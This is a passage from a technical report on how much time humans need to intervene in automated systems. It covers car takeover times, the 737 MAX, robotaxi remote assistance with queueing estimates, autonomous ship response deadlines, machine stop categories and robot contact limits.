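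Holding a phone adds more than a second to the takeover time, so Zhang and colleagues would not allow handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible. They suggest a mounted display as a safer option. Most of the studies tested each driver more than once, and people take over about a second faster the second time, so the average understates how long a driver may take at the first real request.

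Drivers who are given more time to take over respond more slowly, but this does not make a long warning harmful, because they use the time to check the mirrors and sit properly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should not necessarily aim for a short takeover time, since drivers often respond quickly just because the situation is urgent.

### Time for the manoeuvre itself

More recent work concentrates on the time left after the first input. Liang and colleagues define the time budget, the time from the request to the limit of what the automation can handle, as

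time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

If that limit is a collision, the time budget corresponds to the time to harm, and the takeover time corresponds to the time needed. The buffer then has to cover at least the machine's response time. Braking at 4 m/s² uses 3.1 seconds of the buffer from 90 km/h and 4.2 seconds from 120 km/h. Any remaining buffer gives the driver time to choose a better manoeuvre and correct mistakes.

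Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets that earlier experiments had recommended, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. In these experiments, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.0 seconds. They also describe a separate experiment in which researchers tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate.

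The six-second average is less informative than it appears, because researchers could recommend only time budgets they had tested. Two of the studies compared 4 seconds with 7 and recommended 7, and another tested only 10 seconds and recommended 10. Some studies judged success by collisions, while others asked drivers how comfortable they had felt. The average is useful mainly as evidence that much of the takeover remains after the first input.

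A time budget can also be too long, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict the driver's takeover time from its sensors and the traffic, add a buffer, and time the request accordingly. They hypothesize that results improve as the budget grows, then decline slowly once it is longer than necessary, and they recommend simulator experiments to measure this relationship.

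An adaptive time budget can help when the car can choose when to request a takeover, but it does not give the driver more time when the sensors detect an obstacle late. Also, if the car predicts a takeover time of 3 seconds for someone who needs 6, the buffer shrinks by 3 seconds.

### What simulators cannot show

Only 5 of the 129 studies in the pooled analysis used a real car. Simulators let researchers repeat a dangerous situation safely, but participants know that a crash cannot hurt them, which may make them slower to act. Zhang and colleagues expect simulators to show correctly whether a condition speeds drivers up or slows them down, but they are less confident that the number of seconds measured in a simulator carries over to the road.

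Liang and colleagues compare the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real vehicles, which took only 1.14 seconds on average. These were test vehicles with trained safety drivers whose job was to watch the road and intervene, so the average does not show that ordinary drivers are faster on the road. The differences in people and tasks may explain as much of the gap as the difference between a simulator and a car.

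An experiment is also too short to reproduce months of uneventful use. On the test track, some drivers sat and watched the car hit an object after only half an hour of reliable automation. It is hard to know how much worse this becomes after a year of commuting. Participants rarely arrive drunk or fall into a deep sleep, and they know somebody is observing them.

Researchers often leave people who never respond out of the average takeover time, because they have no time to record. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this makes the published average too low and excludes the drivers who matter most for safety.

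### Why the mean is the wrong figure

Takeover times are skewed because a few people take far longer than the rest. If a designer sets the takeover window at the mean takeover time, a large share of drivers will be too slow.

Liang and colleagues list a group of younger drivers who had been reading when a low-urgency request came. They took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. Suppose their times follow a log-normal curve, a common choice for skewed data of this kind. With mean m and standard deviation s, the time within which a share p of drivers respond is

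t_p = exp(μ + z_p·σ), where σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2

Here z_p comes from the standard normal distribution and is 1.645 for 95 per cent and 2.326 for 99 per cent. For these drivers, μ is 1.17 and σ is 0.47.

| Share of drivers who have responded | Time since the request |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 s |
| 59% (the mean) | 3.6 s |
| 95% | 7.0 s |
| 99% | 9.6 s |
| 99.9% | 13.8 s |

A window of 3.6 seconds would be too short for about four drivers in ten. If the takeover request came 7 seconds before a collision, one driver in twenty would not have touched the controls by impact. These drivers were in no hurry, so an urgent signal would shorten the times, but some drivers would still take much longer than the rest.

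The choice of percentile affects how far ahead the car's sensors must detect an obstacle. At 90 km/h with braking at 4 m/s², the distance is about 170 metres to give the average driver in this group enough time, and almost 320 metres to give 99 per cent of them enough time.

Anything that slows the average driver also tends to increase the differences between drivers. In the pooled analysis, the correlation between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation was 0.82. If a handheld device adds 1.3 seconds to the mean, it will therefore probably add more at the 99th percentile. A designer who adds a fixed allowance to every driver's time will underestimate how long the slowest drivers need.

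A small experiment provides little evidence about the slowest driver in a thousand, so the last row of the table depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. That curve may not apply to a sleeping driver. Zhang and colleagues say their averages are unsuitable for estimating crash risk or setting a generally safe time budget.

If some people do not respond, a high percentile of response time may not exist. On the test track, 28 per cent of drivers crashed, so no time window would have covered 95 per cent of them in that situation. The 72 per cent who did not crash are also well short of the 90 per cent that ISO 26262's annex gives for a "normally controllable" hazard.

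In a large fleet, even a small share of late responses matters. If the cars issue a million takeover requests a year and drivers respond in time to 99.9 per cent of them, a thousand requests are still answered too late or not at all. The percentile determines how often the car has to operate without the driver's help, and the manufacturer has to design for those cases too.

### The delay assumed for pilots

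Aviation regulators specified such delays long before automated cars existed. Advisory Circular 25.1329 from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes how to test the effects of an autopilot failure on an airliner, allowing for a delay before the pilot reacts.

A test pilot lets a simulated fault develop until a pilot in service would recognise it, waits for a set recovery delay, and then corrects it. The delay is longer in cruise than during manoeuvres, because a pilot in cruise may be doing other work with hands off the controls, while a pilot who is manoeuvring is already following the aircraft closely. Engineers then check that the aircraft has not banked too far or come under too much load.

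The method links the time allowed for the pilot to intervene to the limits on the autopilot's responses. Suppose a fault can roll the aircraft at 10 degrees per second and the pilot waits two seconds after recognising it. The aircraft rolls another 20 degrees in that time. If this is too much, the designer can limit the autopilot to 5 degrees per second, which halves the extra roll. The aircraft has to be safe with the same two-second delay.

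A fixed delay applies only to a trained pilot who recognises a particular fault. It does not account for how long recognition takes when several warnings occur together, or for whether the pilot will choose the right correction.

### How the assumption failed in the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a new automatic function, MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing assumed that if it acted wrongly, the pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and respond in about 4 seconds, using a procedure they already knew.

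Boeing kept this assumption despite early evidence against it. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS movement and judged the result catastrophic.

Two aircraft crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS. The same reading also set off a vibrating control column, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of these problems was real while the nose kept going down.

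The captain of the first flight countered MCAS more than 20 times by trimming the nose back up, but it activated again each time. On the second flight, the pilots used the switches that cut off the electric trim, as the procedure required. They could not turn the trim wheel by hand at the speed they had reached, and they restored the electric trim shortly before the crash. A response within 4 seconds would have helped only if it had been the right one and had stopped MCAS permanently.

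*Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) attributes the accidents to faulty sensors and to poor design and testing for human users. The pilots did not understand the system or know that it was installed. The 4-second delay starts at recognition, so it cannot begin until the pilot has some idea of what to recognise.

NTSB reviewed the assumptions and reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the stabiliser's movement alone, without the other alerts that a sensor failure would cause. It recommended that the FAA make Boeing reassess the aircraft with all the alerts and indications that pilots might face, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It also recommended checking other airliners for the same kind of assumption and developing better methods for testing such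 assumptions before certification.

Similarly, an experiment that gives drivers one clear warning measures their takeover time in a favourable case. A car that loses a sensor may also disable its cruise control, display several messages and brake unexpectedly. Estimates of how long a driver needs should come from tests that include all of these events.

### Drivers who did not act on a visible hazard

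NHTSA's investigation EA22-002, closed in April 2024, examined crashes of Tesla cars with Autopilot, a level 2 system that the driver has to supervise at all times. In 59 of the crashes, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least 5 seconds before the impact, and in 19 of these for 10 seconds or more. In most of the crashes with sufficient data, the driver braked or steered very late or not at all.

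Five seconds is longer than almost all the average takeover times in the experiments, but most participants had heard, seen or felt a takeover request. A level 2 car that has failed to recognise a stationary vehicle does not issue one, so the driver has to notice both the hazard and the car's failure to respond. The time needed then depends on how recently the driver looked at the road and whether they still thought it necessary to look.

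NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much control it gave them. Tesla had already recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings and checks through a software update. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

The figures do not show how often supervising drivers prevent a crash, because investigations start from collisions and a successful override leaves none to report. They do show that a visible hazard and several seconds to respond do not establish controllability. The later San Antonio crash followed the same pattern with another manufacturer's system, which used a camera to check where the driver was looking.

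### Whether a person should be the fallback

Researchers and manufacturers disagree about whether a car should rely on its driver when the automation reaches its limits. Relying on the driver is easiest to justify in a narrow operating domain. If a car drives itself only on mapped motorways, its map shows where they end, so it can issue a takeover request early, keep driving while the driver gets ready, and repeat the request if the driver doesn't respond. Even a driver who needs 25.7 seconds to take over is then in no danger.

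The experiments support parts of this case. Sound and vibration shorten takeover times, and people respond faster to requests they can anticipate. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza conclude in *It's about time!* (2022) that earlier requests enable safer responses to conflicts. A person can also handle situations that are hard to program for, such as a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road.

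The main argument against relying on drivers to take over is what human factors researchers call the irony of automation. The more reliable the system, the less attention drivers pay to it and the less able they are to take over when it fails. Because failures are rarer, drivers get less practice at handling them and have less reason to expect them. The test-track crashes happened after only 30 minutes of driving with such a system.

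Those who favour a human fallback can reply that the strongest evidence against it comes from supervised systems. Level 2 automation requires people to watch for a rare event for hours without doing anything, which people are bad at, whereas Level 3 only requires the driver to respond to a clear signal. Cameras in the car can also detect a driver who is asleep or has left the seat, so the car can act before a request becomes urgent.

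Critics answer that a car can request a takeover only if it detects that it is reaching its limits. It can predict the end of a motorway, but its sensors may miss an unlit car. Cameras that monitor the driver are also only a partial solution, since the 21 drivers on the test track were looking straight at the object. A camera can detect where drivers are looking much more easily than whether they understand that the car will not brake.

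Responsibility is also disputed. Calvert and colleagues argue that people should not bear responsibility unless they had control, and that takeover times of 2 to 26 seconds make it doubtful whether drivers always have it. A manufacturer may answer that a driver who accepts the task and then ignores a clear warning has made a choice. That answer is reasonable if the warning was long and the driver was free to respond, but poor if the car handed over two seconds before a collision.

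Much of the disagreement is about what the car does if nobody responds. If it can keep driving safely until the request expires and then reach a minimal risk condition, the person is needed mainly to continue the journey, and a slow response causes delay rather than injury. UN Regulation No. 157 takes this approach with its ten-second transition demand. If the car needs the driver to avoid a collision, its safety depends on the slowest drivers and on those who never respond. The evidence supports the first arrangement much better.

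Some researchers would reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the automation takes over only when a camera detects that the driver is distracted. This keeps the driver in practice and avoids long periods of passive watching, but the driver loses the free time that is one of the main reasons to buy an automated car.

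## How long a remote supervisor needs

When a robotaxi with nobody in the driving seat encounters a situation it cannot handle, such as a lane blocked by a fire engine, it calls a person in an operations centre, who may be in another country. How soon that person can help depends partly on what the company allows them to do.

### Four kinds of remote support

Regulators have not settled on names for these roles. A draft of the UN rules on automated driving contained 19 references to remote activities but defined only remote termination, according to *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. In October 2026, the United Kingdom sent the UN working group a paper that sorts the terms into four categories. The first two columns below follow GlobalAutoRegs' summary of that paper. The third is an estimate based on what the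 person must do before acting.

| Category | What the remote person does | Shortest realistic window |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Drives the vehicle | Seconds, if already driving when the hazard appears |
| Remote assistance | Supplies information while the automated system keeps driving | Usually minutes |
| Remote fleet management | Observes vehicles without driving them | Minutes |
| Remote termination | Disables automated driving features until someone lifts the block | Minutes, as someone first has to find a reason |

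Only remote driving can meet a window of a few seconds. *Remote Driving* (2023), the Law Commission's advice to the British government, defines it as a person outside a vehicle controlling it on a public road over a wireless connection. That person is already watching the road and only has to react. A remote assistant who receives a call has to find out where the vehicle is and what has gone wrong. They may answer a simple question within seconds, but a designer cannot count on that for every call.

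A termination command may reach the vehicle in a fraction of a second, but the supervisor takes much longer to decide to send it. The command is therefore better suited to a fault that affects a whole fleet, such as a defective software update, than to a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The vehicle also needs to be able to stop itself safely once the command arrives, because nobody else is driving it.

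Companies divide the work differently. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, says its assistants advise the vehicles "but do not directly control, steer, or drive" them. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle, by sending it a prompt to move at 2 mph (about 3 km/h). TechYes (2026) reports that Tesla's staff occasionally drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a compromising position without waiting for someone to reach it. In the UK's scheme, Tesla's practice is remote driving. Waymo's prompt is closer to assistance, although it also makes the vehicle move.

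### What distance adds

The network delays both the picture and the reply. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey that The Verge News covered, Waymo put its delay at about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. If the delay applies in each direction, a remote driver loses 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. In the earlier example of a car at 90 km/h with an obstacle 150 metres ahead, the window would shrink from 2.9 seconds to 2.6 or 2.4.

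That loss matters much less at low speed. Suppose a remote driver takes one second to react, the network adds half a second, and the car then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 1.3 m | 0.1 m | 1.4 m |
| 10 mph | 6.7 m | 2.5 m | 9.2 m |
| 90 km/h | 37.5 m | 78 m | 116 m |

At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the car stops in about two car lengths. Remote driving at motorway speed would require a much clearer road and a connection that never drops or lags.

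Lost connections are routine in a large fleet. If each vehicle has a working link 99.9 per cent of the time, about three vehicles in a fleet of 3,000 are out of contact at any moment. A car under remote control keeps moving until it detects the loss. At 50 km/h, a car that waits half a second before it treats the link as lost travels 7 metres in that time, then needs another 24 metres to stop, braking at 4 m/s². A shorter timeout reduces this distance but causes more unnecessary stops when the signal drops briefly.

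There is no agreed limit on delay. Seven US companies answered questions from Senator Markey, whose office concluded from the variation in their answers that each company decides for itself how much delay is a safety risk. Markey plans a bill that would set standards for delay and for the qualifications of remote staff. NHTSA is considering a chapter on remote assistance in its voluntary guidance, but its consultation runs until July 2027.

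A remote supervisor also sees only what the cameras cover and does not feel the car brake or lean. A supervisor who misreads the scene may give bad advice quickly. All seven companies claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office argues that an NTSB investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. A fast answer improves safety only if it is correct or the vehicle can reject it.

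A remote assistant also needs time to understand the situation. Drivers in simulators take much longer to control the car well than to make a first input, even though they have been sitting in it all along. The assistant has not seen the approach to the scene and may have been helping a vehicle in a different city a moment earlier, so there is little reason to expect them to be faster than those drivers when the problem is complicated.

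Waymo told Markey that its exchanges "typically last only seconds". This is plausible when a stationary or slow-moving vehicle needs an answer to a narrow question, such as whether a lane is closed. It is weaker evidence about urgent hazards, because the length of an exchange may not include the time the vehicle took to detect that it needed help or any wait for an available assistant.

### Waiting for a free supervisor

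Unlike a driver in the car, a remote supervisor usually looks after many vehicles, so a call from one may arrive while they are busy with another. Engineers can estimate the wait with formulas that telephone companies developed for switchboards.

Suppose 20 vehicles each call once every 30 minutes on average, and a call takes 60 seconds on average. Calls arrive at a rate λ of 20/30, or 0.67 per minute, and a supervisor can complete μ = 1 call per minute. With one supervisor, the probability that a call waits longer than t minutes is

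P(wait > t) = (λ/μ)·e^(−(μ − λ)t)

For 10 seconds, or one-sixth of a minute, this gives 0.67 × e^(−0.056), or 63 per cent. So 63 per cent of callers wait longer than 10 seconds, even though the supervisor is busy only two-thirds of the time.

With c supervisors who share all the calls, the formula becomes

P(wait > t) = C·e^(−(cμ − λ)t)

Here C is the probability that all of them are busy when a call arrives. If a = λ/μ, the standard expression for it, known as the Erlang C formula, is

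C = A / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + A), where A = (a^c/c!)·c/(c − a)

| Supervisors for 20 vehicles | All busy when a call arrives | Call waits more than 10 s | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 63% | 120 s |
| 2 | 17% | 13% | 7.5 s |
| 3 | 3.3% | 2.2% | 0.8 s |

Three supervisors almost solve the problem, but each then handles calls only 22 per cent of the time, and a company that wants quick answers has to pay for the idle time. Sharing calls across a larger fleet helps somewhat. Three supervisors for 60 vehicles is the same ratio as in the first row, but the share of calls that wait more than 10 seconds falls from 63 to 38 per cent.

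These results assume that calls arrive independently and at a steady rate, that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, and that supervisors take them in order without breaks. They also assume that waiting vehicles do not reduce the number of new calls, although a vehicle that is already waiting cannot call again. Allowing for this lowers the figure for one supervisor from 63 to about 55 per cent, which doesn't change the conclusion.

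The assumption that calls are independent matters much more. A power cut may put out the traffic lights across a district, or a faulty map update may cause problems for every vehicle at the same junction. If all 20 vehicles call at once, three supervisors can answer only three immediately. The last vehicle waits 17/3 minutes (5 minutes 40 seconds) on average, or 19 minutes with one supervisor. To answer everyone within 10 seconds, the company would need nearly one supervisor per vehicle. Shared supervisors are therefore least likely to help in time during widespread failures, when people most want their help. The European Commission has proposed that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures.

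Real fleets are hard to check because none of the seven companies disclosed how often its remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) does report about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles, and more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 705,600 minutes of work a week, so even if they were never idle, they could spend less than two minutes on each ride and could not watch every vehicle continuously.

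The ratio alone does not show whether 70 agents are enough. If all 3,000 vehicles were on the road and called as in the example, the centres would receive 100 calls a minute but could complete only 70, so the queue would keep growing. If the calls took 15 seconds instead of 60, only about 25 agents would be busy at a time, and almost no call would wait. To assess staffing, a regulator needs to know how often vehicles call, how long the calls take and how many arrive together at the busiest times.

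Even if a supervisor answers a call within 10 seconds, the full response takes longer, because the supervisor still has to understand the scene and reply, and the vehicle then has to act. A designer should therefore plan on a window of minutes for shared supervision. The vehicle has to stay safe by itself during the wait and also if no answer comes.

### Comparing the operator with a deadline at sea

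Ships usually allow more time. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, point out that most merchant ships move slowly and have more room to manoeuvre than cars. Ships are also valuable enough, and can do enough damage, to justify the cost of a staffed control centre. Rødseth and colleagues describe a ship's autonomy with two times, both for a particular operating scenario:

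- The maximum response time, T_MR, is the most time an operator could take to get to the controls, understand what is happening and start acting.
- The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship operating safely without the operator.

An operator may leave the controls if the time available before they must respond (T_DL) is longer than the maximum time they need to respond (T_MR). Rødseth and colleagues suggest rough T_MR values of 20 minutes for a sleeping crew and one minute for a crew that is awake but doing other work. These are examples rather than measurements, and the actual times depend on the ship's procedures.

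The comparison leads to four ways of sharing the work.

| Arrangement | Where the operator is | How long the automation can cope alone |
|---|---|---|
| Operator exclusive | Always at the controls | No time |
| Operator assisted | Near the controls, and judges how long to leave them | Some time, but the system cannot calculate it |
| Autonomous control | Away for a known period | A calculated time longer than T_MR |
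| Full autonomy | Not at the controls | Long enough for all expected events |

A ship may change arrangement during a voyage. Its bridge might be unstaffed on a clear night at sea and fully staffed in port.

Suppose two ships approach each other head-on, each at 12 knots, and one detects the other at 6 nautical miles. They close at 24 knots and would meet in 15 minutes. If the first ship needs 5 minutes to turn clear, its response deadline, T_DL, is 10 minutes. An operator who needs one minute to respond can safely do other work, but the crew cannot be asleep if they would then need 20 minutes. In this example, T_DL equals the intervention window because it already excludes the time for the turn. An engineer who measured the deadline to the collision would overestimate the window by 5 minutes.

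Each function on a ship has its own deadline, and the shortest one applies to the whole ship. If a generator fault leaves the ship with 4 minutes of battery power for steering, the operator has 4 minutes to respond, even if it has 10 minutes before it must turn to avoid another ship.

Rødseth and colleagues build these times into what they call an operational envelope, the conditions and scenarios that the ship and its supporting systems were designed to handle. It covers traffic, weather and the state of the equipment, and it assigns each task to the automation, a person or both. In the terms used for cars, this is an operating domain with the human's duties added. A response envelope instead limits what an override may make the machine do.

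The purpose is to let authorities approve a ship for a type of operation instead of a single route. In the paper's example, a return voyage between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway consists of 20 operations, which reduce to six general cases such as sailing in sheltered water. If the owner then showed that every new case in another fjord falls within one of the approved ones, the ship could move there without repeating the whole approval.

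The method compares the right two quantities, but both are hard to establish. T_MR is a maximum, and the experiments with drivers suggest that human response times may have no maximum, because some people never respond. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, also expects one person to oversee several ships on long ocean crossings. That operator has to finish with one ship before turning to the next, so T_MR must include the time a ship waits, which grows if a storm or satellite outage affects the ships together.

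T_DL depends on predicting how other ships will move, and Rødseth and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally impossible to know what a person steering another ship will do in a complex situation. If the oncoming ship turns the wrong way, the 10 minutes in the example may shrink to three. A deadline is reliable only if the designer calculated it for the worst manoeuvre the other ship could reasonably make.

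### What the code for autonomous ships asks

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in 2026 and invited governments to apply it from 1 July. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* is not mandatory, so its provisions use "should". Like Rødseth and colleagues, IMO asks for a defined operational envelope that includes how tasks are divided between people and systems. A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a fallback state that its designers have already planned and assessed for risk.

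Several provisions concern the time and means to intervene:

- Crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take responsibility.
- The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, independent of that system and able to give control immediately.
- The connection should keep its full capacity after any single failure. Someone or something should monitor its performance, and the ship should enter a fallback state if necessary.
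- Remote operators should know the state of the connection and which location has control, and two locations should never have control at once.
- One human master should be responsible for the ship at any given time, on board or ashore, and should be able to intervene.

"Ample" and "immediately" apply to different parts of the timeline. A switch can transfer control at once, but an operator who has just sat down may need several minutes before using that control safely. The chapters on human oversight, connectivity and remote operation give no figure for either the operator's response or the network delay. They also don't require comparing T_MR with T_DL, although that would be a sensible way to show that the time is ample. The shipowner and the national authority have to agree on how much time is enough for a particular ship.

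IMO does address shared attention. If an authority has approved a control centre's operators for one ship, adding a second may require a review of the assumptions behind the approval. A control station that handles alerts from several ships should be able to transfer some of those ships to another station, and abnormal conditions that affect more than one ship should trigger an alarm. These measures help with simultaneous failures only if another station has qualified people free.

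IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records some governments' view that the work does not yet cover connectivity and network governance sufficiently and needs an analysis of network capacity. The committee also postponed a proposal on interaction between people and automation until a trial period, in which governments will report their experience with the code. It plans to start designing that trial period in December 2026.

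IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships*. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

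## Deciding which responses are allowed, and how hard

A robotaxi needs a fallback while it waits for a remote supervisor, and a driver who grabs the wheel of an automated car can cause a crash as well as prevent one. Engineers therefore decide in advance which responses are allowed, and how hard they can be, for both fallbacks and overrides.

### From a list of responses to a set of limits

The work has four steps:

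1. List every response the machine could make, including mild ones such as a warning.
2. For each response, ask whom it could hurt, and in which states of the machine and its surroundings.
3. Limit how quickly the response may build up, how strong it may become, how long it may last and where it may happen.
4. Name the default, which is what the machine does when nobody acts.

The table works through the first three steps for a driverless taxi.

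| Response | Whom it could hurt | When it is wrong | What to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Anyone who relies on the warning | Nobody who hears it can act | How long the car waits for a reaction |
| Slow down | People in the car behind | Fast, dense traffic | Deceleration and how suddenly it starts |
| Stop | Passengers and people in the car behind | In a tunnel or a motorway lane | Deceleration and stopping place |
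| Hold still | Passengers, people waiting for an ambulance | On a level crossing, in front of a fire station | Duration and place |
| Pull over | Cyclists, pedestrians, anyone under the car | After a collision | Speed, distance and direction |
| Retreat | People behind the car | Something blocks the rear sensors | Speed and distance |
| Hand over | Everyone nearby | The person needs more time than is left | Shortest time at which it is allowed |

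*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the survey of robot safety, points out that the same command can have different physical consequences in different states, so nobody can judge from the command alone whether it is acceptable. The third column is therefore necessary, because an envelope that permits "pull over" is incomplete unless it names the states in which that response is allowed.

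Limits on how hard an override can respond protect people other than those it is meant to help. Suppose two cars are travelling at 90 km/h, 25 metres apart, when the first one brakes. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the first car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks by 10.5 metres and the cars do not touch. If it brakes at 7 m/s², the second driver would need a gap of 37.5 metres to stop in time, so the cars collide. Hard braking may still be right when a child is in the road, because the people in the second car have seat belts and a crumple zone, but it is wrong when the obstacle is a plastic bag.

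A separate limit applies to how suddenly braking starts. Engineers call the rate at which deceleration changes "jerk" and measure it in metres per second cubed. A car limited to 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s² of braking. This is gentler on passengers, but there may not be enough time for it in an emergency.

The default response needs the most care because the machine uses it when information is poor or nobody answers. A good test is what would happen if the machine had misjudged its situation. Holding still requires little information about the surroundings, whereas a car that pulls over must locate the kerb and detect anyone beside the car and anything underneath it. On a motorway, however, holding still may be more dangerous than pulling over, so the default can differ between parts of the operating domain, as long as the machine can reliably detect which part it is in.

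### Stopping with and without power

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

| Stop category | Power to the motors during the stop | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Off |
| 1 | On, so that the motors can bring the machine to a controlled stop | Off |
| 2 | On | On, so that the machine can hold its position |

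A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts, so it works even if the software has crashed or the motor electronics are giving wrong commands. A category 2 stop depends on the control system continuing to work, so it suits a routine pause, such as an arm waiting for someone to load the next part. The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, because a fault in the control system may be the reason someone pressed the button.

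Cutting the power is safe when the machine then stops by itself without hurting anyone, as a level conveyor belt does. A heavy grinding wheel may spin for much longer after a power cut than it would if its motor slowed it down, so a category 1 stop can protect a worker's hand sooner than a category 0 stop. Many robot arms have spring-applied brakes that engage as soon as the power goes off and keep the arm from sagging.

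When the power is cut, a gripper that needs power to stay closed drops its load. The designer can fit a spring that keeps it closed instead, but the spring will also keep hold of a trapped finger. A drone with several rotors falls when it loses power. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 30 metres takes about 2.5 seconds, and the drone hits the ground at 87 km/h. Its equivalent of a category 1 stop is to land and then switch off the motors. An operator might still cut the power in the air if the drone were about to hit something and the collision would do more harm than the fall, so the envelope should state when that is allowed and over which places.

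### Robots that have to balance

A two-legged robot also falls if it loses power. If it tipped over like a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. Its knees may buckle and change the fall, but someone standing next to it is in danger either way.

In a category 1 stop, such a robot might finish its step, crouch and lock its joints before the power is cut. Engineers usually add a timer that cuts the power anyway if a controlled stop takes too long. The humanoid that Ding and colleagues studied needed up to a second to reach a balanced standstill. A half-second timer could make it fall in mid-stride, while a two-second timer would let a malfunctioning robot keep walking for two seconds. People's distance from the robot therefore matters as much as the timer. Those who stay farther away than its height and the reach of its arms are out of range of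 most falls.

No published ISO standard yet sets requirements for this kind of machine in industry. In the proposal for a new standard, BSI says that ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes balancing robots; ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around; and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". They may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. It applies only in workplaces that the public cannot freely enter, and it excludes robots that people ride, wear or steer entirely by remote control. A second part is to cover how companies build such robots into a particular application.

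In 2026 the text became a committee draft, so national standards bodies comment on it and can still change it substantially. According to ZDNet Korea's news report *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), ISO approved the work in May 2025 and aims to publish around May 2028, with more than 120 experts from 17 countries taking part. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade body A3, called this schedule fast for a standard. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* records that work on a European and German version began in March 2026.

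Chinese companies made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). Until the standard appears, manufacturers and their customers have to work out for themselves what a safe stop is for each robot and task.

### How hard a robot may touch someone

The separation distances calculated earlier keep a moving robot arm away from people. Some robots work so close to people that contact is likely, and the specification ISO/TS 15066 permits the contact if its force and pressure stay below the limits for each region of the body.

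Force and pressure limits are both necessary. A force of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object, produces a pressure of 5 N/cm² if a flat plate spreads it over 20 square centimetres. If the same force acts through a screw head of one square centimetre, the pressure is 100 N/cm². An arm that is harmless with a padded gripper may therefore exceed the pressure limit with a screwdriver, even though its motors push no harder.

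The specification also sets lower limits for clamping, where the robot presses a body part against a table or wall, than for a brief blow, after which the body part can move away.

The pressure limits draw on studies in which researchers pressed a probe against various points on volunteers' bodies, slowly increased the force and recorded when it began to hurt. Pain generally begins before injury, so the limits leave some margin. But the volunteers were healthy adults who expected the pressure. An older person with fragile skin may be injured at a lower pressure, and a startled worker may pull back into another machine. The method is also of little use for contact with a blade or a hot tool, which no pressure limit makes acceptable.

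Engineers convert a force limit into a speed limit. For a brief blow, a simple model treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k and assumes that the spring absorbs all the energy of the collision. The highest speed is then

v = F/√(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_body + 1/m_robot

F is the permitted force, and the two masses are those of the body part and the robot's moving parts. The next table shows how the formula behaves with invented values of 150 newtons for the force limit, 50 N/mm for the stiffness and 5 kilograms for the body part.

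| Situation | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| Arm with 10 kg of moving mass | 0.37 m/s |
| Arm with 20 kg of moving mass | 0.34 m/s |
| 10 kg arm, with padding that halves the stiffness | 0.52 m/s |
| 10 kg arm, body part unable to move away | 0.21 m/s |

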